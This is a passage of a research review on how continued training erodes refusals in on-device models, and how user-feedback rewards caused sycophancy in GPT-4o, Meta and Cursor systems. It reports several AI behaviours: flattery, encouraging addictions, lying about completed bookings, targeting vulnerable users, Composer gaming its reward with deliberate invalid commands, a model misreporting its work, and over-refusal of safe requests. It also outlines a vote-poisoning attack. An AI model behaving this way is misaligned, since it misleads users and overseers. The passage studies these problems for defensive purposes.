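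Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) made that comparison in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They also separated two uses of replay, training the model on the stored answers and making it match the original model's scores. They trained instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and school science questions, one after another. The replayed examples were 350 refusals and 150 helpful answers to safe requests. The figures are percentages averaged over three task orders. "Safe refused" refers to a particularly difficult set of harmless requests.

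| Training | Mistral, harmful answered | Mistral, safe refused | Llama-3, harmful answered | Llama-3, safe refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Stored answers only | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Original scores only | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Matching the scores kept both models roughly as they had been. This was a poor result for Mistral, which had already been answering half of the harmful requests. Training on the stored answers made it much stricter, but it then refused two thirds of the difficult safe requests. So the 14.4 percent that Alssum and colleagues measured may largely be caution the model already had after its safety training.

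Developers usually want the model on a phone to stay the same as the one they tested. Score matching suits that aim better, since a model that becomes stricter than the tested version has also drifted. A more balanced set of examples also helps. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed equal numbers of refusals and helpful answers to Mistral, using both kinds of training, it refused 11 to 15 points fewer of the difficult safe requests but answered 1 to 6 points more of the harmful ones.

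The models did about equally well on code, summaries and science questions with or without replay. An owner who judged an update only by performance on tasks like these would not notice that the model refused too little or too much.

### What replay would cost a phone

Alssum and colleagues stored 250 safety examples for the mathematics task. Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens. If each stored answer is 200 tokens long, which is an assumption, and each score takes two bytes, the scores take up

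$$250 \times 200 \times 32{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 3.2 \text{ GB}$$

A phone model with 3 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight, takes about 1.5 GB. The stored scores would need twice as much space as the model they protect. With Llama-3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the total would rise to 12.8 GB.

Keeping fewer examples would save storage. With 50 examples instead of 250, the scores would take 0.64 GB, and attack success after the poisoned mathematics training was 3.5 percent instead of 2.3 percent.

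A phone that trains an adapter may not need to store scores. As long as it keeps the original weights, the software can switch the adapter off and recompute the scores on the stored examples. The phone would then store only the examples' text, which takes a few hundred kilobytes. Paula and colleagues obtained the original model's predictions this way in their study of small models.

Replay also takes training time. At the speed that Geyko and colleagues measured on an iPhone 17 Pro, one pass over 50,000 tokens of stored answers would take about eight minutes and use about 4 percent of a battery charge, not counting the time to recompute the scores. That seems acceptable for an overnight run.

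### One update after another

A personal model would train many times, and the effects of separate updates do not simply add up. Without replay, attack success rose in all six task orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried, on average from 52.1 to 68.7 percent for Mistral and from 5.8 to 33.5 percent for Llama-3. The order made a large difference. When Llama-3 learned the science questions first, its rate was 10.4 percent afterwards, so a developer who tested that update by itself would have thought it fairly harmless. The rate averaged 47.7 percent when the science questions came last.

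The amount of data matters too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.2 percent of harmful requests before training, 2.4 percent after training on 100 examples, and 44.8 percent after training on 5,000. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose only from 7.3 to 9.1 percent. A phone that learned from 20 of its user's messages a day would reach 5,000 in about eight months, but the comparison is rough because the researchers trained on all the examples together and went through them five times.

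A cheap way to monitor such a sequence is the measure of change that Paula and colleagues computed after every update, from the model's next-word probabilities on fixed prompts:

$$D = \sum_{y} p_k(y)\,\log\frac{p_k(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed, comparing $p_0(y)$, the probability the original model gives to the next token $y$, with $p_k(y)$, the probability after update $k$. It is zero if nothing has changed. After the first of three tasks, it was 3.0 for Gemma and about 0.5 for Qwen and Llama. Gemma's accuracy on that task had risen by 33 points, so the update would have looked successful to anyone checking only the task. Gemma later forgot more than the other models.

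The arithmetic task caused the largest jump in all three models, whether they learned it first or last. A limit that triggers an automatic rollback would therefore have to account for both the model and the task. Paula and colleagues want to build such a system, but they did not test refusals and think the measure needs more validation first.

Training on arithmetic also lowered all three models' arithmetic scores by 11 to 21 points compared with the version just before that training. The training answers contained only the final number, so the models may have learned to skip the working.

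### Short answers do the most damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, also found very short answers to be harmful, this time to refusals. They measured how hard each training example would push on the weights:

$$G_i = \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta_0) \rVert$$

$G_i$ is the length of the gradient for example $i$, where $\ell$ is the error on that example and $\theta_0$ is the model before training. Three separate models were each fine-tuned on a different set of 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly: those with the largest gradients, those near the median, and a random sample. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

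| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Random | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| Near the median | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Examples with large gradients had answers of 11.5 tokens on average, compared with 55 tokens for examples with gradients near the median. Many of the large-gradient examples asked the model to classify something or pick a fact out of a text. Chat models have learned to answer at length, so a one-word answer differs sharply from what they would have written and produces a large gradient. The topic of an example has little effect on the size of its gradient.

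Bach and colleagues then trained models on four tasks in a row, keeping only the fifth of the examples closest to the median gradient. Averaged over the stages, attack success fell from 36.7 to 10.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2 to 18.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Shrinking the large gradients instead helped much less (31.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B), which suggests that what a model learns from the examples with large gradients matters as well as the size of the updates they cause.

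Answer length doesn't fully explain the damage, however. The film-review task that Alssum and colleagues used also has one-word answers, yet on clean data it did the least damage of the three tasks. One possible reason is that a model trained to reply "positive" or "negative" replies to harmful requests in the same way, and a judge would count such a useless answer as safe.

The filter needs no safety examples, but it would be awkward to use on a phone. It lengthened training by half and discards four fifths of the data. The median user in the movie-tagging test by Geyko and colleagues had only 36 records and would be left with seven. Tags and ratings are short answers, so the filter might remove much of what personalization is supposed to learn.

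The training method may matter as well as the examples. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them should change it less. If this also holds for refusals, agents that learn from their users' reactions would have an advantage, but only if those reactions reward the right things. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) disputes the contrast and argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think.

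Developers can also prepare a model before they release it, which would require no extra computation on the phone. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for weights at which later training does little harm. Mistral and Qwen models prepared this way kept more of their safety score when they were later trained on the Alpaca dataset.

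### Is the loss of refusals ordinary forgetting?

The success of replay is the best argument that the loss of refusals is a form of forgetting. Alssum and colleagues treated safety training as just another earlier task, and methods designed to preserve earlier tasks worked. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also describes the loss as a form of forgetting. But replay keeps training the model to refuse, so it would work whatever the cause.

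Guo and colleagues think this kind of fine-tuning weakens refusals more than general ability. They first gave Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training, after which it answered none of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples. It now answered 72.4 percent of the harmful requests, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 74 to 71 percent. Llama-3.1-8B went from answering none of the requests to answering 85.7 percent, but its MMLU score also fell substantially, by 14 points.

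Ten safety examples were then enough to bring attack success back to zero. Guo and colleagues conclude that the damaged model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. As evidence, they read out which words each layer favoured and found that the tendency to refuse still grew from layer to layer, but the tendency to comply now grew faster.

Two of their other experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97 percent of the preference for refusing. But the last layer feeds directly into the choice of words, so copying it would transfer most of the behaviour no matter where the damage was. Forcing each answer to begin with an apology cut attack success from 85.7 to 34.9 percent, but a refusal naturally follows an apology, even in a model with weak refusals. The quick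 recovery is better evidence. Showing that refusals recover unusually quickly would also require measuring how many examples it takes to restore a lost skill in arithmetic or coding.

In the results from Bach and colleagues, the model that forgot more of its skills was the safer one, which is another reason to doubt that refusals weaken through simple forgetting. After ordinary training on the four tasks, Qwen3-4B had lost an average of 18.5 points on tasks it had learned earlier, and Qwen2.5-7B had lost 1.7. Yet the attack success rate, averaged over the stages, was 16.6 percent for Qwen3-4B and 36.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. With so few models this could be chance, but it means a test of skills is a poor substitute for a test of refusals.

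The weakness may come partly from how developers teach models to refuse. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words. The researchers trained one model to give a fixed refusal and another to give an unrelated fixed sentence, and both learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps. On matched prompts, a fixed refusal also produced a gradient eight times as large as a refusal that explained what was wrong with the particular request. A stock refusal is apparently an unusual response that a model learns quickly and can lose just as quickly.

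Zhang and colleagues trained models on refusals that included explanations. They then trained the models further on 10,000 harmless examples and measured the percentage of answers that a language model judged harmful.

| Model | Stock refusals, before | Stock refusals, after | Explained refusals, before | Explained refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 75 | 29 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | 87 | 11 | 70 |
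| Llama-3-8B | 42 | 80 | 35 | 61 |

Explained refusals were better at both points, but the share of harmless answers still fell by about two fifths for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and by two thirds for Mistral-7B. The way a model learned to refuse therefore explains at most part of the fragility. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible causes from earlier research, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and that models tend to revert towards what they learned from their original, much larger training data.

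The second explanation that Qi and colleagues offered, a push towards helpfulness, deserves more attention. In the tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, ordinary fine-tuning made Llama-3 answer more harmful requests, but it also cut refusals of difficult safe requests from 72.4 to 11.1 percent. The model had become more willing to answer both kinds of request, as one would expect if the training data contained thousands of examples of an assistant following instructions and none of it declining.

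The most plausible explanation is that new training overwrites refusals as it does other learned behavior, but refusals are lost sooner because they depend on a narrow habit and nearly every new example trains the model to comply. If so, harmless data is enough to weaken refusals in a model that keeps learning on a phone, and regularly including a few examples of refusals in the training should prevent much of the loss.

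### Newer models and the phone's own tests

Most of these models are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 date from 2023, and Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. The newest one with refusal tests is Qwen3-4B, from 2025. Under ordinary training, its attack success rate was 16.6 percent, the lowest of the three models Bach and colleagues compared. Their filter reduced it to 6.0 percent. Gemma-2-9B was also fairly robust. Its rate rose from 2.1 to 8.5 percent on average over the six task orders Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in models that take sound as input.

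The open models that researchers tested for refusals have between 2 and 9 billion weights. This seriously limits conclusions about the largest models, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to them. It matters less for phones, which run models of about this size. A bigger gap is that the training data came from public collections, so none of these studies tested whether a model still refuses after training on a person's actual messages.

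A phone could in principle run such a test after each update, but it would need a second model to judge the answers. Alssum and colleagues used a judge with 8 billion weights, more than twice as many as Apple's smaller phone model. Counting typical refusal phrases takes less compute but is less accurate. The phone could instead send its answers to the developer for judging, but even though the test questions would not be private, the answers might reveal something about what the model had learned from its owner.

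Measuring how much training changes a model's internal activity is not a reliable way to check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Researchers can find a direction associated with refusing by subtracting the model's average activity on harmless requests from its average activity on harmful ones. In Mistral, score matching left this direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original), yet the model answered 46.7 percent of harmful requests. Training on stored refusals changed the direction much more (a cosine similarity of 0.72), and the model answered 1 percent.

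Without a good test, the phone could retrain the refusals after every update. Ten safety answers of 200 tokens each would take about 20 seconds per pass at the speed Geyko and colleagues measured. The developer would have to choose the examples carefully and include safe requests, or the model would gradually become too strict, and the phone would have no good way to detect that either.

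## GPT-4o in April 2025: learning from users' approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw it. Further training had made the model less honest, much as harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward for answers that users liked. OpenAI trained and tested the update centrally, with far more resources than any phone has, and still released it to a service with 500 million weekly users.

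That number comes from OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short account published within days. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It describes how the model went well beyond compliments, confirming people's doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them to act on impulse and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI regards this as a safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

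### Four days from release to withdrawal

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. This removed much of the problem without retraining. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

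OpenAI could act this quickly because everyone was using the same model, which ran on OpenAI's servers, and the company had kept the old version. If every phone had trained its own adapter, OpenAI would have had to get each phone to discard that adapter. The company might also have taken much longer to notice a pattern, since each user would have been complaining about a different model.

### How the votes entered the training

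By April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, its engineers test many small changes separately, combine the good ones and train a new version. The last stage is reinforcement learning with several rewards. The rewards measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behavior), and whether users like it.

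The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it newer data. OpenAI suspects that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its shorter account, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

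OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Neither account describes a test in which engineers removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the votes.

### Why approval rewards flattery

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. Of people in this position, 60 percent would give a thumbs-up to the true answer, that the plan will probably lose money, and 75 percent would give one to a flattering answer that calls the plan brilliant. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the average reward is 0.60 for the true answer and 0.75 for the flattering one.

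Most people like the honest answer, but the flattering one scores higher. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, so the model learns to flatter. The votes don't record why people liked an answer. Someone who has to ask whether a plan is good often can't judge the reply, and if the plan fails, they lose their money months after they voted.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses this standard objective:

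$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model after training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With only two possible answers, the solution is a formula for the odds of flattery:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{flattering})}{\pi(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{flattering})}{\pi_0(\text{honest})}\; e^{(0.75 - 0.60)/\beta}$$

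If the original model flatters 10 percent of the time, the trained model flatters this often:

| Strength of the penalty, $\beta$ | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% |

A stronger penalty reduces the shift but can't reverse it. For that, the model needs another reward that favours honesty. Suppose a reward for accuracy gives the honest answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.7, and training uses a weighted average in which approval has weight $a$. The flattering answer's advantage is then

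$$0.15\,a - 0.20\,(1 - a) = 0.35\,a - 0.20$$

The honest answer scores 0.025 higher than the flattering one when $a = 0.5$, but 0.01 lower when $a = 0.6$. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, which fits OpenAI's explanation that several harmless-looking changes together pushed the model toward flattery.

### What the tests found

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests of the model's chat performance, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests can block a launch, but in 2025 they mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also talk to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone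 else's.

The April update's results on automated tests generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the update. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the new reward also used. In the business-plan example, approval would have risen from 60 to 75 percent in the test, so the flattery would have looked like an improvement.

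According to OpenAI, some expert testers found that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The company released the update despite these doubts because of the positive signals from users. It now calls this the wrong decision.

Employees gave The New York Times a less flattering account. Its report, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a candidate known internally as HH that won the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The Decoder's summary of the report adds that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, and that managers approved it anyway to favour engagement.

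In both accounts, user data outweighed the doubts of experienced staff, but the accounts differ on how specific the warning was. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's testers had found the problem before the launch, and better tests alone would not have prevented the release. Rolling back a model also restores the earlier version's flaws, and The Decoder notes that the March version OpenAI went back to had its own problems with sycophancy.

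### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

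Later models seem to flatter less. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from October 2026, gives OpenAI's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. In early live use, the share fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release because of how the model behaved. According to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. The model was also less lazy, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by cancelling. OpenAI appears to have acted on its 2025 promise. But it is easier to check whether a model did what it reported than whether it is too agreeable, so the cancellation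 is only indirect evidence that OpenAI would now stop another HH.

Anthropic has found sycophancy in its chatbot Claude too. Its measurements, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, covered conversations in which people sought personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of them overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

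### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has published the kind of numbers missing from OpenAI's accounts. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

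| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful. People often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts started saying goodbye for no reason, in one case replying that way to several lines of gibberish in a row. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

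Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28 percent gain amounts to about 1.28 hearts per thousand answers instead of 1. The same training lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16 percent and its safety scores somewhat. Because people seldom put a heart on a refusal, the reward model sometimes gave refusals low scores even when refusing was right. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

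Thumbs-up votes have similar flaws. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of Meta's work on engaging chatbots, found that users tend to vote at the end of a conversation, when flattery and thanks are common. They also upvote the final answer but not the useful clarifying question that came before it, which teaches a reward model to prefer long answers over asking questions. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using the votes as a direct reward and now use them only as one extra score for ranking candidate answers.

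### A model that learns whom to manipulate

OpenAI and Meta measured averages over all users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, asked what happens if only a few people reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four situations:

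- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted support for a harmful habit such as gambling or drinking.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users wondered whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In political conversations, users revealed their opinion through the way they asked.

Another language model played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

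Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged addictions, lied that bookings had gone through and agreed with extreme political views. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to avoid getting caught.

For the therapy conversations, the researchers then changed most users so that they no longer rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent of users still rewarded it, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first, the users' profiles hinted at who was gullible. But the model also learned to identify vulnerable users when they made up half of the total and the only clue was their favourite colour. This works like a backdoor triggered by a type of user, except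 that no attacker planted it.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training did little, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking conversations, the model being trained went from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

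Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models' scores did not differ from the original's. The added safety examples improved some scores without making the therapy conversations safer, so a developer who relied on these tests could have wrongly concluded that the examples had worked.

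These users were simulated, and some of the set-up was artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice conversations, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and their experiment can't be used to estimate how often it would. The behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights, so it isn't limited to one small model.

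The 2 percent result is the most worrying one for models that learn on a device. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a personal adapter. A shared model has to identify vulnerable users, while a model that trains only on one user's replies, as the agent OpenClaw-RL does, gets all its feedback from that person.

### Preferences, judges and user profiles

Votes are only one possible source of flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three sources. It counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should correct or qualify. A language model did the grading and matched the majority of human graders in 92 percent of 299 cases.

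They first looked at three public collections in which people had chosen the best of two or more answers. For each collection, they subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which people chose the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. Much of the difference came from cases in which the user was right.

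This weakens the idea that people simply prefer flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three to ChatGPT's buttons, the difference rose to 23.4 points when users made unjustified claims about moral or personal matters, compared with −2.3 points for the same kind of claim in Community Alignment. The result seems to depend heavily on who votes and what the site asks them to judge. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, and training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour, as the business-plan example shows.

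The second source is automated judges. Developers often have a language model score answers against written criteria, which can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause this, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write the criteria. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users, even when they had the facts wrong. The researchers then trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on criteria that emphasized each value and, separately, on criteria that suppressed it.

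Inappropriate agreement occurred in 39.9 percent of cases when the criteria emphasized the values, 37.9 percent when the criteria were neutral, and 36.9 percent when they suppressed the values. Emphasizing the values therefore added only 2 points to the neutral result, even though the researchers had selected them to favour agreement. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects. However, the gap between emphasizing and suppressing the selected values grew from 1.7 points after 500 steps to 3.0 after 1,000, and was still widening when training stopped.

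Personalization had the largest effect and involved no training. The researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, as an assistant with memory might. This raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

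The profiles were artificial, and the researchers wrote the questions to elicit agreement, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in real products. The three effects also come from different experiments and can't be ranked precisely. Still, the profile result is relevant to the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's memory as well as its rewards. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The tests on 14 models provide some evidence that the effect is broad.

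### Changing everyone's answers by voting

A company that trains on votes also gives strangers a way to influence its model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker with an ordinary account who could only write prompts and vote on the responses. The federated attackers had much more access, since they could supply training examples or edit weights.

The attacker wants the model to believe in an invented animal called a wag. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that wags live in Africa or that no such species exists. Whenever the model makes the false statement, the attacker gives the response a thumbs-up. The company later trains the model on these votes along with other users' votes, and the model learns to prefer the false statement even when the prompt doesn't ask for a coin flip.

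Hillel and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, using 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker. Before training, the model chose the false statement in 5 percent of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51 percent, or 65 percent if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a wag?". Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

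The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share, much as the number of poisoned updates did in federated learning. In a test with false financial news, the model picked the false headline 34 percent of the time before training and 73 percent of the time after training on 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones. If this holds at a larger scale, millions of honest voters would protect a model less than one might expect.

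The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 votes in total, the model did not repeat the false claims about wags or the financial news. When the attacker supplied half of 10,000 votes, the model repeated the claims about wags 16 percent of the time. Insecure programming was easier to teach. After the standard attack with 200 votes, 60 percent of the programs the model wrote skipped a check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a tendency a model already has than to replace what it knows.

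Hillel and colleagues used small open models, and a large company may filter its users' votes. Limiting how many votes from one account enter the training would probably help, much as Gboard's timer limits how often one phone contributes. So would ignoring votes on prompts that dictate the possible answers. The researchers didn't test such defences, and an attacker could get around a limit by opening many accounts.

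### Cursor's coding model: a new version every five hours

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can update its coding model several times a day. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how this works. Composer, the model, edits programs and runs commands for its users. Each cycle takes about five hours:

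1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts all the model's weights accordingly.
3. It runs a set of automated tests, including its own coding benchmark, to look for significant losses.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle is short because rewards are most useful when they concern the version being trained, and they go out of date as the model changes. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

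Composer also learned to cheat in two ways. First, Cursor had originally thrown out examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a bad score. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Second, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of answers with edits fell sharply until the engineers noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward.

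Jackson and colleagues argue that a model will find it harder to get away with cheating when it works with real users than in a simulation, because users are trying to get work done and will object. Each attempt to cheat then becomes a kind of bug report. The argument is a good one when applied to programming, where people soon find out whether the code works. It is weaker for personal advice, because users liked the answers that made GPT-4o's update harmful.

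Automated tests can run within five hours, but some problems take longer to appear. OpenAI needed a weekend of live use to recognize the flattery in GPT-4o. On Cursor's fastest schedule, a model could go through nine more updates in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one.

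## OpenClaw-RL: a personal agent retrained by its user's reactions

OpenClaw-RL, which Wang, Chen and colleagues published in March 2026 and later revised, retrains a model on the reactions of one person or a few people. It loads the new weights into the working agent without testing them first, whereas Cursor retrains one model on the reactions of many programmers and tests each version before releasing it. The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer, where it can read and write files and use other software.

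The agent's model runs and is trained on a connected server. A copy of the project's code page, scitix's *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), lists eight graphics processors as the default, because the system answers requests, judges answers and trains at the same time. Training only a LoRA adapter, with about 0.8 percent of the weights, takes fewer processors, but still far more hardware than a phone has. A user who owns the server can keep all conversations private, but then the developer of the original model cannot see how the weights have changed.

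### From a reply to new weights

Suppose a user asks the agent how much of a budget is left, and the agent answers without opening the budget file. The user replies, "No, check the file first." The system then does the following:

1. The user's computer sends the reply to the server, which already has the request and the agent's answer.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads the answer and the reply. It scores the answer +1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. This answer gets −1.
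3. The judge also decides whether the reply contains anything that would have improved the answer. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Open the budget file before giving figures."
4. A teacher model reads the original request with the hint added. It doesn't write a new answer, but computes how probable each word of the old answer is now that the hint is there. In the March version, the teacher is the agent's own model.
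5. Once 16 such samples have accumulated, the server trains on them and loads the new weights into the agent, which keeps answering requests in the meantime.

The next message can also come from a tool. If the agent runs a command and gets an error, the judge scores that step −1. The system discards a turn that has neither a clear score nor a hint.

The scores and hints complement each other. Almost every turn can get a score, but a score of −1 doesn't show what was wrong. A hint can show this, because the teacher's probabilities fall for words that conflict with the hint and rise for words that fit it. Hints are rarer, since users don't often explain what they wanted.

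### The combined loss

Training minimizes the sum of two losses, one for the score and one for the hint, with equal weight:

$$L = L_{\text{score}} + L_{\text{hint}}$$

For each token of the answer, the first part is

$$L_{\text{score}} = -\min\big(\rho\, r,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.28)\, r\big)$$

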